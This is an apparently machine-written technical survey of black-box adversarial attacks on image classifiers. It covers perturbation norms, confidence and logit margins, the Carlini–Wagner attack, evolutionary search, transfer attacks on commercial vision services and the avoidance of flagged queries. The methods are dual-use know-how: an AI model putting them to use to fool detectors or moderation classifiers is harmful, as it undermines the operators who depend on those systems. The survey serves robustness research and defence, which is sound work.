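# Black-box adversarial attacks that control prediction confidence and perturbation size

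## Adversarial examples, confidence scores and black-box access

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a small, deliberate change to a picture that makes the classifier mislabel it. For example, the classifier may label a picture "gibbon" when people still see a panda. Some attacks use the classifier's internal parameters, but a black-box attacker can only send in images and read the classifier's answers. Two measures of such an attack's success are the size of the change and the probability that the classifier assigns to its wrong answer. An attacker normally wants a small change and a high probability, but a higher probability generally requires a larger change.

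### From pixels to probabilities

A classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the usual format, in which a grey picture has one brightness value per pixel, between 0 and 1, and a colour picture has three, for red, green and blue. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels therefore has 150,528 numbers.

Many of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks. Chitic explains how they work in *Evolutionary Algorithm-based Adversarial Attacks Against Image Classification Convolutional Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Luxembourg. Small filters slide across the picture and respond to local features such as edges. Further layers combine those responses into larger features, and the last layer turns them into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax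 function then converts the logits into probabilities.

Suppose a classifier has only three classes, panda, cat and macaw, and a photograph produces logits of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 66.5% for panda, 24.5% for cat and 9.0% for macaw. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. This is why attackers often work with the logit margin, the gap between the wrong class's logit and the largest other one.

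Softmax guarantees only that a classifier's outputs are positive and sum to one, so the word "probability" needs some care. Only testing can show whether predictions made with 66.5% confidence are right about two times in three, a property called calibration.

### Where adversarial examples came from

An adversarial example is an image x + r made by adding a small perturbation r to an image x that the classifier labels correctly. The altered image still looks natural, but the classifier mislabels it.

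NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces attacks of this kind back to 1988 and mentions work from 2004 on evading linear spam filters. The modern subject dates from 2013, when two groups independently used gradients to build adversarial examples. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as each input value changes. By NIST's account, Biggio and colleagues looked for examples of maximum confidence, while Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation.

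Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They defined the search as finding the perturbation r of least Euclidean length that, when added to an image x, makes the network assign x + r to a chosen class while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. This problem is hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the network's loss on the chosen class, adjusting the weight until they found a close image that the network misclassified.

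Random noise has a much weaker effect. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to pixel values that range from 0 to 1. About half of the digits still received the right label even though they were hardly readable, while none of the adversarial digits did, with a distortion of about 0.06. Digits built to fool one network also fooled others, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of networks.

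A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a reason. A linear model's score is a weighted sum of its n inputs. If every input moves by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the score, and the weights have average magnitude m, the score rises by εmn. The effect grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε. With 150,528 inputs, an average weight magnitude of 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the score rises by about 10.5, far more than needed to change the panda prediction in the three-class example.

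They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work, and built the fast gradient sign method on this idea. The method takes the gradient of the training loss, keeps only its signs, and moves each pixel value by ε in the direction that increases the loss. It needs only one gradient computation and works well. The linearity explanation assumes that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same linear piece of the network's function. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that they did not, and that there was more non-linearity along the adversarial direction than along a random one. Theorists were still working on an explanation in 2026, when *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) studied the question for convolutional networks.

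### Targets, and the size of a change

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class, which is harder. The added difficulty depends on the class chosen, so Carlini and Wagner ran their attacks with a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest one. Success rates from targeted attacks are comparable only when the researchers chose their targets the same way.

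Three norms are commonly used to measure the size of a perturbation. If a picture of four grey pixels with values (0.50, 0.20, 0.80, 0.40) is changed to (0.53, 0.20, 0.76, 0.40), the perturbation is (0.03, 0, −0.04, 0).

- The L0 norm counts the changed values: 2.
- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
- The L∞ norm is the largest single change, 0.04.

Some experimental papers scale pixel values from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255, so budgets of 8/255 and 8 can be the same. In a colour image, L0 may count either pixels or individual colour values. Carlini and Wagner count pixels.

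The norms can also rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour picture by 8/255 gives an L∞ norm of 0.03 and an L2 norm of about 12, while changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives 1 for both. The single-value change is therefore much smaller under L2 but about 32 times as large under L∞.

None of these measures really tracks what people notice. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the simplest counterexample. Hardly anyone can tell when a picture has been slightly rotated or shifted, yet the norm of the difference is large because nearly every pixel has changed.

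*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) directly tested whether pixel p-norms track what people can see. Participants increased a perturbation until the picture looked just noticeably different from the original, and 42 of the 68 passed the attention checks. One comparison changed 288 red values in a photograph of a cat, all by the same amount. When those values were scattered at random, the median participant stopped at a change of 62 on the 0 to 255 scale. When they were around the cat's eyes, the median was 37. Both versions changed the same number of values, so if any p-norm tracked visibility, participants would have stopped at the same point in each. The experiment used only three photographs, and participants could go back to the original, which a real inspector may not have. Even so, one clear mismatch is enough to refute the idea that a fixed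 norm marks the limit of visibility.

A measure closer to human sight is structural similarity, or SSIM. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, started from the assumption that human vision is highly adapted to extracting structure from a scene, and built a measure of how much of that structure survives. SSIM compares the two pictures through small matching windows. Write m₁ and m₂ for the mean brightness in the two windows, v₁ and v₂ for the variances, c for the covariance, and k₁ and k₂ for small constants that keep the denominator away from zero. Then, for one pair of windows,

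SSIM = (2m₁m₂ + k₁)(2c + k₂) / ((m₁² + m₂² + k₁)(v₁ + v₂ + k₂))

and the score for the whole picture is the average over all windows. It runs from −1 to 1, and identical pictures score 1. Brightening a window evenly lowers only the factor with the means, because the pattern inside the window is intact. Noise breaks up the pattern and lowers the factor with the covariance.

SSIM gives a rough sense of how much a given budget changes an image. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, reports mean SSIM of 0.85, 0.63 and 0.47 at L∞ budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports a mean of 0.892 at 8/255, but even at that budget a minority of perturbations were perceptible on close inspection.

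SSIM doesn't fully capture visibility either. In the experiment by Sen and colleagues, pictures that people found just noticeably different had clearly different SSIM scores depending on the kind of perturbation. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine quality measures, on the grounds that individual measures can give conflicting results for adversarial images and that an attacker can optimise against them too. A norm is best read as a perturbation budget that everyone can compute in the same way, and work where visibility itself matters needs human judgements.

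### What the attacker can see

With white-box access, the attacker has the model's architecture and all its parameters, and can compute gradients exactly. With black-box access, the attacker can only query the model, sending an input and receiving an answer. How useful each query is to the attacker depends heavily on what the answer contains.

A score-based attack uses the class probabilities. If a faint change to the panda picture raises the probability of "cat" from 24.5% to 24.9%, the attacker learns that the change is useful, even though the prediction is still "panda". With enough such comparisons, the attacker can estimate the gradient. Changing one pixel value at a time takes an extra query for each value, or 150,528 queries for a single estimate on a 224 by 224 colour picture. Practical attacks therefore estimate the gradient from a sample of changes, or do without it.

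In a label-only attack, the attacker sees the predicted label, such as "panda", without a confidence score. Small changes to the image usually leave the label unchanged, so these attacks tend to look for the boundary where the label flips and work along it. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) note in *How stealthy is stealthy?* that label-only methods are generally less efficient, but that commercial vision services frequently return confidence scores for their top few classes. Score-based access is therefore a realistic assumption for such services, though not necessarily for every system.

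A transfer attack avoids this problem by using a substitute model. In the version that Chitic describes, the attacker sends the target a set of images and trains the substitute on the target's outputs. The attacker then uses white-box methods on the substitute to create adversarial images and sends them to the target. The attacker can also use existing models as substitutes, without querying the target during the search. Both approaches rely on the target making the same mistake as the substitute, and even when it does, its confidence may differ.

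Queries cost money, though usually not much. *From Head to Tail* (2025), which studies a different kind of attack on face-recognition models, gives a price of $0.001 or more per call, so 100,000 calls would cost at least $100. According to *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), an attack with 121 queries per image costs about 15 to 21 cents on commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. NIST says recent black-box methods typically use fewer than 1,000 queries.

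Getting noticed may be the attacker's bigger problem. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) argues that because many deployed classifiers exist to catch bad content, a flagged query is much worse for the attacker than one that passes. It cut the number of flagged queries to a few hundred, but *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that this is still enough to alert a defender. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) proposes label-only attacks that minimise a weighted total of flagged and unflagged queries, for any ratio of the weights. Most experiments simply count queries, which is reasonable as long as one remembers that the count doesn't show how many were flagged.

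### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary algorithms need only a numerical score for each candidate, so they suit score-based access. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) survey their uses in attack and defence in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*.

The attacker starts with a population, here a few dozen slightly altered copies of the original picture. The classifier evaluates each copy, and a fitness function turns its output into a score for ranking the candidates. For a targeted attack, the score might be the probability of the chosen wrong class, minus a penalty for the size of the perturbation. In selection, the algorithm favours fitter pictures as parents. Crossover makes a child by combining some regions from one parent with the rest from another, and mutation makes small random changes to a few pixels. The fittest of the old and new pictures form the next generation, and the process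 repeats until a picture meets the goal or the queries run out.

Mutation keeps the population varied so that it does not settle too early on near-copies of one mediocre picture. Evolving 40 pictures over 100 generations can take up to 4,000 queries. A search can instead keep a single picture, try a random change and retain it only if the score improves. Fitness can also consist of several numbers, with selection based on the trade-offs between them.

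### What "success" leaves open

Every one of these searches needs a rule for when to stop. The most common is top-1 success, meaning that the wrong class ranks first. In the earlier example with three classes, suppose one attack on a panda image produces logits of 2.0 for panda, 2.1 for cat and 0 for macaw, and another produces 2, 7 and 0. A table of success rates would count the two attacks equally because cat ranks first in both, but the confidence in "cat" is 49% after the first and 99% after the second. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages that passes uncertain cases to human analysts. Under a similar rule, analysts would probably review only the image with 49% confidence.

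Measurements on real classifiers also show that error rate and confidence can rank models differently. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked two MNIST classifiers with the same method and the same limit on perturbation size. A simple softmax classifier got 99.9% of the adversarial digits wrong, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A deeper network got fewer wrong, 89.4%, but its average confidence was higher, at 97.6%.

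Chitic's thesis calls an adversarial image "good enough" if the classifier merely ranks the target class first, and "τ-strong" if the classifier gives that class a probability of at least τ, a threshold the attacker sets in advance. These requirements can differ greatly when there are many classes, since with 1,000 classes a wrong class can rank first with a probability barely above 0.1%.

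## How much perturbation a higher confidence costs

An attacker who has made a classifier call a panda "cat" at 49% confidence can usually raise that figure to 99%, but only with a larger perturbation. How much larger depends on the classifier, the scale of its logits and, in part, how the attacker defines the goal. White-box experiments measure the increase most accurately, because exact gradients let an attack get close to the smallest perturbation that works. That minimum is the same for a black-box attack on the same classifier, but black-box attacks usually use a larger perturbation.

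### Four ways to state the goal

Let δ be the perturbation and p(x + δ) the probability of the wrong class for the altered image. In every version, the pixel values must stay within their valid range.

- Threshold form: find the smallest ‖δ‖ for which p(x + δ) ≥ τ.
- Budget form: find the highest p(x + δ) for which ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
- Weighted sum: find the lowest value of ‖δ‖ − λ·p(x + δ), where λ is the amount of perturbation the attacker would accept for one unit of probability.
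- Pareto front: find every image whose confidence no other image can match with a smaller perturbation.

*The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (Grosse, Smith and colleagues, 2018) used the threshold form, with the L2 norm and a confidence above 0.95. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) studies the simpler problem in which any misclassification counts, whatever its confidence. Even that problem has no closed-form solution, and iterative solvers return an upper bound on the minimum perturbation. Likewise, when an attack finds an image that reaches a confidence threshold τ, the size of its perturbation is an upper bound on the minimum needed, and a better search might find a smaller one.

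The attack in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* has a fixed perturbation budget, and its largest perturbation was exactly 8/255 in every setting. Attacks with a fixed budget normally use all of it, because a slightly larger perturbation nearly always raises confidence a little further. The size of such a perturbation therefore mostly reflects the limit the researchers chose.

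The threshold and budget forms both describe a curve that gives the highest confidence reachable at or below each perturbation size. The curve never falls, because a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows. Where it rises without jumps or flat stretches, the two forms have the same solutions. For example, if 0.87 is the smallest perturbation that reaches 95% confidence, then 95% is the highest confidence reachable within 0.87. An attacker can trace the whole Pareto front by solving either problem repeatedly with different values of the confidence threshold τ or the perturbation budget ε.

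The weighted sum is more awkward. Its best solution always lies on the Pareto front, but some points on the front are not the best solution for any weight. Suppose that only three altered images are available:

| Image | Perturbation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 50% |
| B | 1.0 | 70% |
| C | 1.5 | 99% |

All three points are on the front. Moving from A to B adds 0.5 of perturbation and gains 20 percentage points of confidence, while moving from B to C adds another 0.5 and gains 29 points. Any weight that makes the first move worthwhile also makes the second worthwhile, so maximizing the weighted sum gives A or C, never B. An attacker who needs 70% confidence would therefore use a perturbation of 1.5 when 1.0 would be enough. This happens wherever the front is non-convex, meaning that it lies below a straight line between two of its points.

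A simple fix is to give no credit for confidence beyond the target. If everything above 70% counts as 70%, C has no advantage over B, and any λ above 2.5 selects B. The capped sum therefore solves the threshold problem. Plain weighted sums are still common. For example, POBA-GA, an evolutionary attack, uses one to rank its candidates.

### From logit margin to probability

Many attacks work with the logit margin κ instead of the probability, so it helps to know how the two convert. Take the softmax formula for the wrong class t and divide the top and bottom by exp(zₜ):

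pₜ = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ≠ₜ exp(−(zₜ − zⱼ)))

With K classes, the sum has K − 1 terms. The strongest rival contributes exactly e^(−κ), and every other rival contributes at most that. If the rest are far behind, the sum is close to e^(−κ), and if they all tie with the strongest it is (K − 1)e^(−κ). So

1 / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−κ)) ≤ pₜ ≤ 1 / (1 + e^(−κ))

With two classes, the bounds are equal, so the margin determines the probability. With more classes, solving the bounds for κ shows that the required margin lies between ln(τ/(1 − τ)) and ln(τ/(1 − τ)) + ln(K − 1).

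| Confidence threshold τ | Least margin that can reach it | Margin that always suffices, 10 classes | Margin that always suffices, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 5.1 | 9.9 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 9.1 | 13.8 |

For 1,000 classes and τ = 0.75, the required margin is therefore between 1.1 and 8.0, depending on how the image's remaining probability is spread over the other classes.

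A score-based attacker never sees the logits but can still compute the margin. Taking logarithms of two softmax outputs and subtracting cancels the shared denominator:

ln pᵢ − ln pⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ

In the example from the previous section, the panda and cat probabilities were 66.5% and 24.5%. The logarithm of their ratio is 1.0, which is the difference between their logits of 2 and 1. This calculation needs probabilities with enough decimal places. With two classes and probabilities rounded to two decimals, every logit difference above about 5.3 gives 1.00 and 0.00.

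### A linear example

Consider a classifier with two classes whose logits are linear in the pixel values. On the clean image, the log-odds of the wrong class (the logarithm of its probability divided by the other's) are −4, which is a probability of 1.8%. Each unit of L2 perturbation in the most effective direction raises the log-odds by 8. With two classes, the log-odds are the logit margin, so the smallest perturbation that reaches confidence τ has length

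d(τ) = (4 + ln(τ/(1 − τ))) / 8

The predicted class changes at a perturbation size of d = 0.50. Reaching 75% confidence requires d = 0.64, 95% requires 0.87 and 99.9% requires 1.36. Going from misclassification to 75% confidence adds only 0.14, but 99.9% requires nearly three times the perturbation that first changes the class.

In the formula, the 4 represents the perturbation needed to undo the correct prediction, which is the same at any confidence threshold. The logarithm represents the extra perturbation needed to reach the required confidence, and it has no upper limit. Reaching 99% confidence takes a total perturbation of 1.07, 99.9% takes 1.36 and 99.99% takes 1.65, so each further nine adds about 0.29. Both parts are divided by the slope, 8, so an attack on a classifier with a steeper slope needs a smaller perturbation.

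Even for this simple classifier, a weighted sum of perturbation and probability misses some solutions on the Pareto front. Probability follows an S-shaped curve as the perturbation grows, flat at first, steep around the boundary and flat again, so the best solution for any weight λ is either the untouched image or one with a confidence of at least 82%. The 75% solution at 0.64 is on the Pareto front but isn't optimal for any λ. Replacing probability with log-odds makes the front a straight line. Without a cap, this is no better, because all points tie at one weight and every other weight pushes the solution to one extreme or the other.

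### Temperature and calibration

Engineers often adjust a classifier's confidence by dividing all its logits by a constant T, called the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, which is a standard correction for an overconfident model. The predicted label stays the same because the order of the classes does not change.

With T = 2, the log-odds in the example start at −2 and rise by 4 per unit of perturbation.

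| Confidence required | Cost at T = 1 | Cost at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| 95% | 0.87 | 1.24 |
| 99.9% | 1.36 | 2.23 |

Raising the temperature from T = 1 to T = 2 leaves the decision boundary at 0.50, so the classifier is no harder to fool, but it doubles the perturbation needed beyond the boundary to reach a given confidence. An altered image that had 95% confidence at T = 1 now has 81%, and the attacker must perturb it further to get back to 95%. The perturbation needed to reach a confidence τ therefore depends on calibration, and can differ considerably between two classifiers.

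Defensive distillation, an early defence that Carlini and Wagner broke, shows the opposite effect. It trains a network at a high temperature, such as 100, and then runs it at a temperature of 1, which leaves the logits about 100 times too large. Carlini and Wagner found that the total absolute size of the logits averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one. Multiplying the logits in the linear example by 100 would reduce the perturbation needed for 99.9% confidence from 1.36 to 0.51, barely more than the distance to the boundary. In their experiments on MNIST, the distance to the nearest adversarial image they could find had almost no correlation with the distillation temperature (−0.05). Earlier attacks had failed on these networks because the probabilities were so extreme that their gradients rounded to zero.

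Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, point out that temperature scaling is similar to this defeated defence. The comparison is fair for robustness, since neither moves the decision boundary much. But a softer softmax does force an attacker who has to reach a fixed τ to use a larger perturbation, which matters for a system that acts only on confident predictions.

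### Where deep networks depart from the straight line

Carlini and Wagner tested the linear picture on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They moved in a straight line from each image to its adversarial version and recorded the target class's logit along the way. The logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9, so the probability followed roughly the S-shaped curve of the example. This is decent evidence for the linear picture up to the decision boundary, where their images stopped, but weaker evidence beyond it, where an attacker enlarges the perturbation to gain confidence. The logit could also curve noticeably and still have a correlation above 0.9.

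Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked at the bending directly. They expanded the network's output around an image x in the usual way:

f(x + e) ≈ f(x) + eᵀg + ½ eᵀHe

Here e is a small change, g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how quickly the gradient changes. The largest eigenvalues of H were on average about ten times as large at adversarial images as at the originals, so the gradient at an original image is a poor guide to the gradient near the adversarial one. Some of this curvature probably comes from the softmax, because an attack that stops at the boundary leaves its image on the steep, bending part of the S-curve.

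That position also makes such images fragile. Dziedzic and Krishnan added random noise to images from attacks that minimised distance, or compressed them. This brought accuracy back to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. When they allowed the attack a larger perturbation, the range of noise levels that restored the right label shrank and eventually disappeared.

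Two further complications would arise even in a perfectly linear classifier. Pixel values cannot go below 0 or above 1, so a pixel that has reached its limit can contribute nothing more. With more than two classes, the target's strongest rival can also change during the attack. For example, after "cat" overtakes "panda", the margin may be limited by "dog", whose score has been rising too. Because of both effects, each further unit of margin requires at least as much added perturbation as the one before. In a deep network, each further unit may require more or less than the one before, so the amount has to be measured.

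### The Carlini–Wagner attack and its κ

The attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016 is the usual instrument for such measurements, because it has a parameter for the margin. It starts from the same problem as Szegedy and colleagues, the smallest δ for which the classifier predicts a chosen class t. An optimiser that works with gradients cannot use this condition directly, since the predicted label stays constant almost everywhere and then jumps. Carlini and Wagner therefore looked for a smoother function f that is zero or less exactly when the attack has succeeded, and minimised

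‖δ‖ + c·f(x + δ)

where c is a positive constant.

They compared seven candidates for f on 1,000 MNIST cases. The candidate max(0.5 − pₜ, 0) reaches zero when the target class has a probability of at least 0.5. With randomly chosen target classes and their preferred treatment of the pixel limits, it succeeded in only 55% of cases. The best candidate, max(maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ, 0), used logits instead of probabilities and succeeded in every case.

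This happens because the S-curve is flat at the start. The gradient of the probability was typically about one millionth around a clean image, compared with about one half at the closest adversarial image. A constant c large enough to get the search moving is therefore about a million times too large once the image leaves the flat region, and the search then moves rapidly towards the target class without limiting the distance. Logits rise at a fairly steady rate, so one value of c works throughout the search. For the same reason, a score-based attacker should do better by following the difference of log-probabilities than the raw probability, at least while the wrong class is still far behind.

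The complete attack for the L2 norm works as follows.

1. Replace each pixel value by ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1), where wᵢ can be any number. The result always lies between 0 and 1, so the optimiser can ignore the pixel limits.
2. Define f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ, −κ), where x′ is the altered image.
3. Minimise the squared L2 length of the perturbation plus c·f(x′) by gradient descent.
4. Repeat with different values of c, using a binary search to find the smallest one that succeeds.
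5. Round the pixel values to the 256 levels of a real image file, and repair the image if the rounding has undone the attack.

The κ in the second step is a cap of the kind described above. Suppose the logits are 2 for panda, 7 for cat and 0 for macaw, and the target is cat. The largest non-target logit minus the target logit is −5. With κ = 0, f equals 0 and a positive margin doesn't lower it, so the optimiser reduces the margin to get a smaller perturbation, until the two logits are nearly level. With κ = 10, f equals −5 and can still fall to −10, so the optimiser increases the margin until cat leads by 10.

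In the linear example, the cap ensures that the squared length plus c times f is smallest at a margin of exactly κ whenever c is at least (4 + κ)/32, so increasing c further changes nothing. In real networks a larger c does some harm, because gradient descent then moves towards the target first and reduces the distance later. Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and that above 1 it always succeeded but with larger perturbations. In 70% of cases, the smallest c that worked gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one found, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

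"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" describes the weighted and constrained problems as equivalent, in the sense that some c gives both the same solution. This is reasonable for a loss that stops falling once the goal is reached, provided the margin is not flat at that point. But one of the paper's seven candidate losses was built on cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which keeps rewarding extra confidence. For that loss, a suitable c may not exist, depending on the shape of the front.

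### What extra margin costs on real networks

The best-known distances from Carlini and Wagner's paper were measured at κ = 0, so the perturbations only had to reach the decision boundary. For random targets, the average L2 perturbation was 1.76 on MNIST, 0.33 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on ImageNet.

*DNNShield* (Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) ran the attack at higher margins on the ImageNet classifiers VGG16 and ResNet50 to produce test images for a detector. The target was either the next class in the index or the class with the lowest predicted probability.

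| Network and target | L2 at the lower κ | L2 at the higher κ |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, next class | 1.69 (κ = 10) | 7.43 (κ = 70) |
| VGG16, least likely class | 2.24 (κ = 10) | 8.07 (κ = 70) |
| ResNet50, next class | 1.63 (κ = 30) | 9.22 (κ = 140) |
| ResNet50, least likely class | 2.07 (κ = 30) | 11.56 (κ = 140) |

The mean confidence was 100.0% in all eight cases. Probability alone therefore doesn't distinguish the images at the lower κ from those at the higher κ, although their average perturbations differ by a factor of 3.6 to 5.7. For this reason, Samavatian and colleagues measured confidence by how many standard deviations the top logit lies above the mean logit. In the one example they illustrate, they judged the perturbation still invisible when this figure was raised from 4.18 to 12, but it became much larger beyond 12.

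The ResNet50 figures also show that each extra unit of margin requires more perturbation as the margin grows. Between κ = 30 and κ = 140, each unit required about 0.069 for the next class. The first 30 units required at most 1.63 in total, or 0.054 each, including the perturbation needed to overcome the original prediction. The perturbation per unit is constant in the linear example with two classes, so that example would underestimate the perturbation needed for very large margins here. The pixel limits and the changing rival classes might be enough to explain the increase, without the network's curvature.

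Versions of the attack for the L0 and L∞ norms used κ = 5, low enough for the probability to be informative. With 1,000 classes, that margin allows any confidence from 13% to 99%, and the measured means ran from 84.8% to 95.3%. If the margins were close to 5, these means are equivalent to the wrong class competing with between 7 and 27 equally strong classes instead of 999. By this rough estimate, a confidence of 75% needs a margin of about 3 to 4.5. An attacker who chose κ = 8 to be safe would reach about 99%, with a larger perturbation than necessary. With score-based access, it makes more sense to read the probability after each query and stop when it reaches τ.

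CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so the guarantee is much tighter, and a margin of 10 ensures at least 99.95% confidence. Dziedzic and Krishnan likewise report almost 100% confidence with κ set to about 10 when they run the attack at high strength.

Grosse and colleagues attacked Gaussian process classifiers, which give both a confidence and a separate estimate of their own uncertainty. They trained each classifier on 750 examples of a small two-class problem, such as telling a handwritten 3 from an 8. They then searched for the smallest perturbation that gave a confidence above 0.95 and an uncertainty no higher than that of the original image. The attack changed the label every time, but the confidence was often just below the target, at around 0.948.

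Requiring low uncertainty as well as high confidence hardly changed the size of the perturbation. On the 3-versus-8 task, the average perturbation was 0.030 with the uncertainty condition and 0.029 without it, and on 1-versus-9 it was 0.053 either way. The experiment did not test a lower τ, so it doesn't show how much of the perturbation was needed for high confidence.

### Why attackers pay for more margin: transfer to other models

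Once the confidence reads 100%, more margin has no visible effect on the model under attack. Its main use is in transfer attacks.

Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST models, each on half of the training data, and tested adversarial images made for one on the other. The share that transferred rose steadily from κ = 0 and levelled off near 100% at about κ = 20. Transfer to a distilled network required κ = 40. With ten classes, a margin of κ = 10 already makes the source model nearly certain, so the gains between 10 and 40 can't have come from a higher probability on that model.

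Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, report the perturbation and the transfer rate side by side. They trained networks of the same design from different random starting points, attacked one and tested the images on another, counting only pictures that both had classified correctly. They also compared two training algorithms, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam. Their results on CIFAR-10 include these:

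| Network | Training | L2 at κ = 0 | L2 at κ = 30 | Transfer at κ = 0 | Transfer at κ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | SGD | 0.178 | 0.991 | 3.9% | 82.9% |
| ResNet18 | Adam | 0.141 | 0.265 | 3.1% | 25.1% |
| VGG11 with batch normalisation | SGD | 0.240 | 1.044 | 3.4% | 86.8% |
| VGG11 with batch normalisation | Adam | 0.201 | 0.462 | 1.4% | 8.5% |

Although the two versions of ResNet18 had the same design and almost the same accuracy, about 93%, a margin of 30 added 0.81 to the perturbation on one and only 0.12 on the other. The most likely explanation is that their logits differ in scale, which is the same effect as temperature but here an unintended result of training. Ravikumar and colleagues mention a penalty on large weights for the SGD models only. Without such a penalty, logits can grow large, and a given margin then takes less perturbation to reach.

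The images made on Adam networks reached their margin with less perturbation, but they transferred far less often. Adam networks can still produce images that transfer well. A different attack, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and an average L2 perturbation of 1.43, made images on the same ResNet18 that transferred 98% of the time. These results suggest that transfer depends largely on the size of the perturbation and that κ helps mostly by increasing it.

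*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) found a similar pattern when it tested adversarial images on the commercial vision services of Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. Across attack methods, the correlation between the average perturbation and the misclassification rate was above 0.8 for the L2 norm but at most 0.41 for the L∞ norm. The study then drew random patterns that moved every pixel value up or down by 0.1, until one fooled a local model or 1,000 tries had passed. These patterns, which used no gradients, caused errors in 39.1% of cases on Google and 16.5% on Amazon. But on a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of 0.1 to every value has an L2 length of about 39, several times the largest figure in the *DNNShield* table, so some of the errors may simply reflect damaged pictures.

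The same study criticises κ as a measure of confidence because it depends on the scale of the network. Its alternative is the gap between the two highest softmax probabilities. In a regression on grouped data, this gap predicted transfer (p = 0.002) and κ did not (p = 0.303). When κ was raised from 60 to 200 on one source model, the attack could no longer produce roughly a quarter of the adversarial images within its iteration limit, and results against Amazon did not improve. The probability gap cannot fully explain transfer either. With ten classes it is already practically 1 at κ = 10, yet Carlini and Wagner's transfer rate kept rising until about κ = 20. Neither measure seems to predict transfer reliably on its own, and κ is especially poor for comparing different source models.

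Too large a κ can also make the attack less successful. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), which compared 18 ImageNet models, found that a higher κ improved the transfer of Carlini–Wagner images only slightly and lowered the attack's success on the source model. *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) generated 9,000 MNIST images at each value of κ and tested them on a distilled network. Success peaked at κ = 50 and then fell for random targets and the hardest targets, because the attack increasingly failed to reach the required margin even on the undefended source model.

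Comparisons of transfer also need to use images with similar confidence. Grosse and colleagues found that their images fooled other models more often than Carlini–Wagner images did, but they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack with κ = 0.7. With two classes, that margin requires a confidence of only 67%, compared with 95% for their own images. This gap may explain part of the difference in transfer.

### Models trained to resist attacks

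Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, increases the perturbation needed to reach the decision boundary. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) tested recent networks trained this way. Their larger CIFAR-10 model classified 93.3% of images correctly before the attack and 70.7% under their best new attack, at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The question of confidence in a wrong label therefore arises only for the roughly 23% of images that the attack changed from correct to wrong. Al-Najjar and Jelasity report how many labels changed but not how confident the new predictions were, so their results don't show how much further perturbation is needed to raise that confidence once an image has crossed the boundary.

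They also use a margin that does not depend on the scale of the logits. It is the largest wrong logit minus the correct one, divided by the gap between the first and third largest logits overall. On a CIFAR-100 model, an attack using cross-entropy left 44.1% of images correctly classified, and the same attack with the scaled margin left 39.6%. Starting with cross-entropy and then switching to the margin, with a short stabilising phase in between, lowered this to 38.9%, nearly as low as a targeted attack that took almost six times as long. The scaled margin can guide a search, but it does not convert into a probability and can't replace τ.

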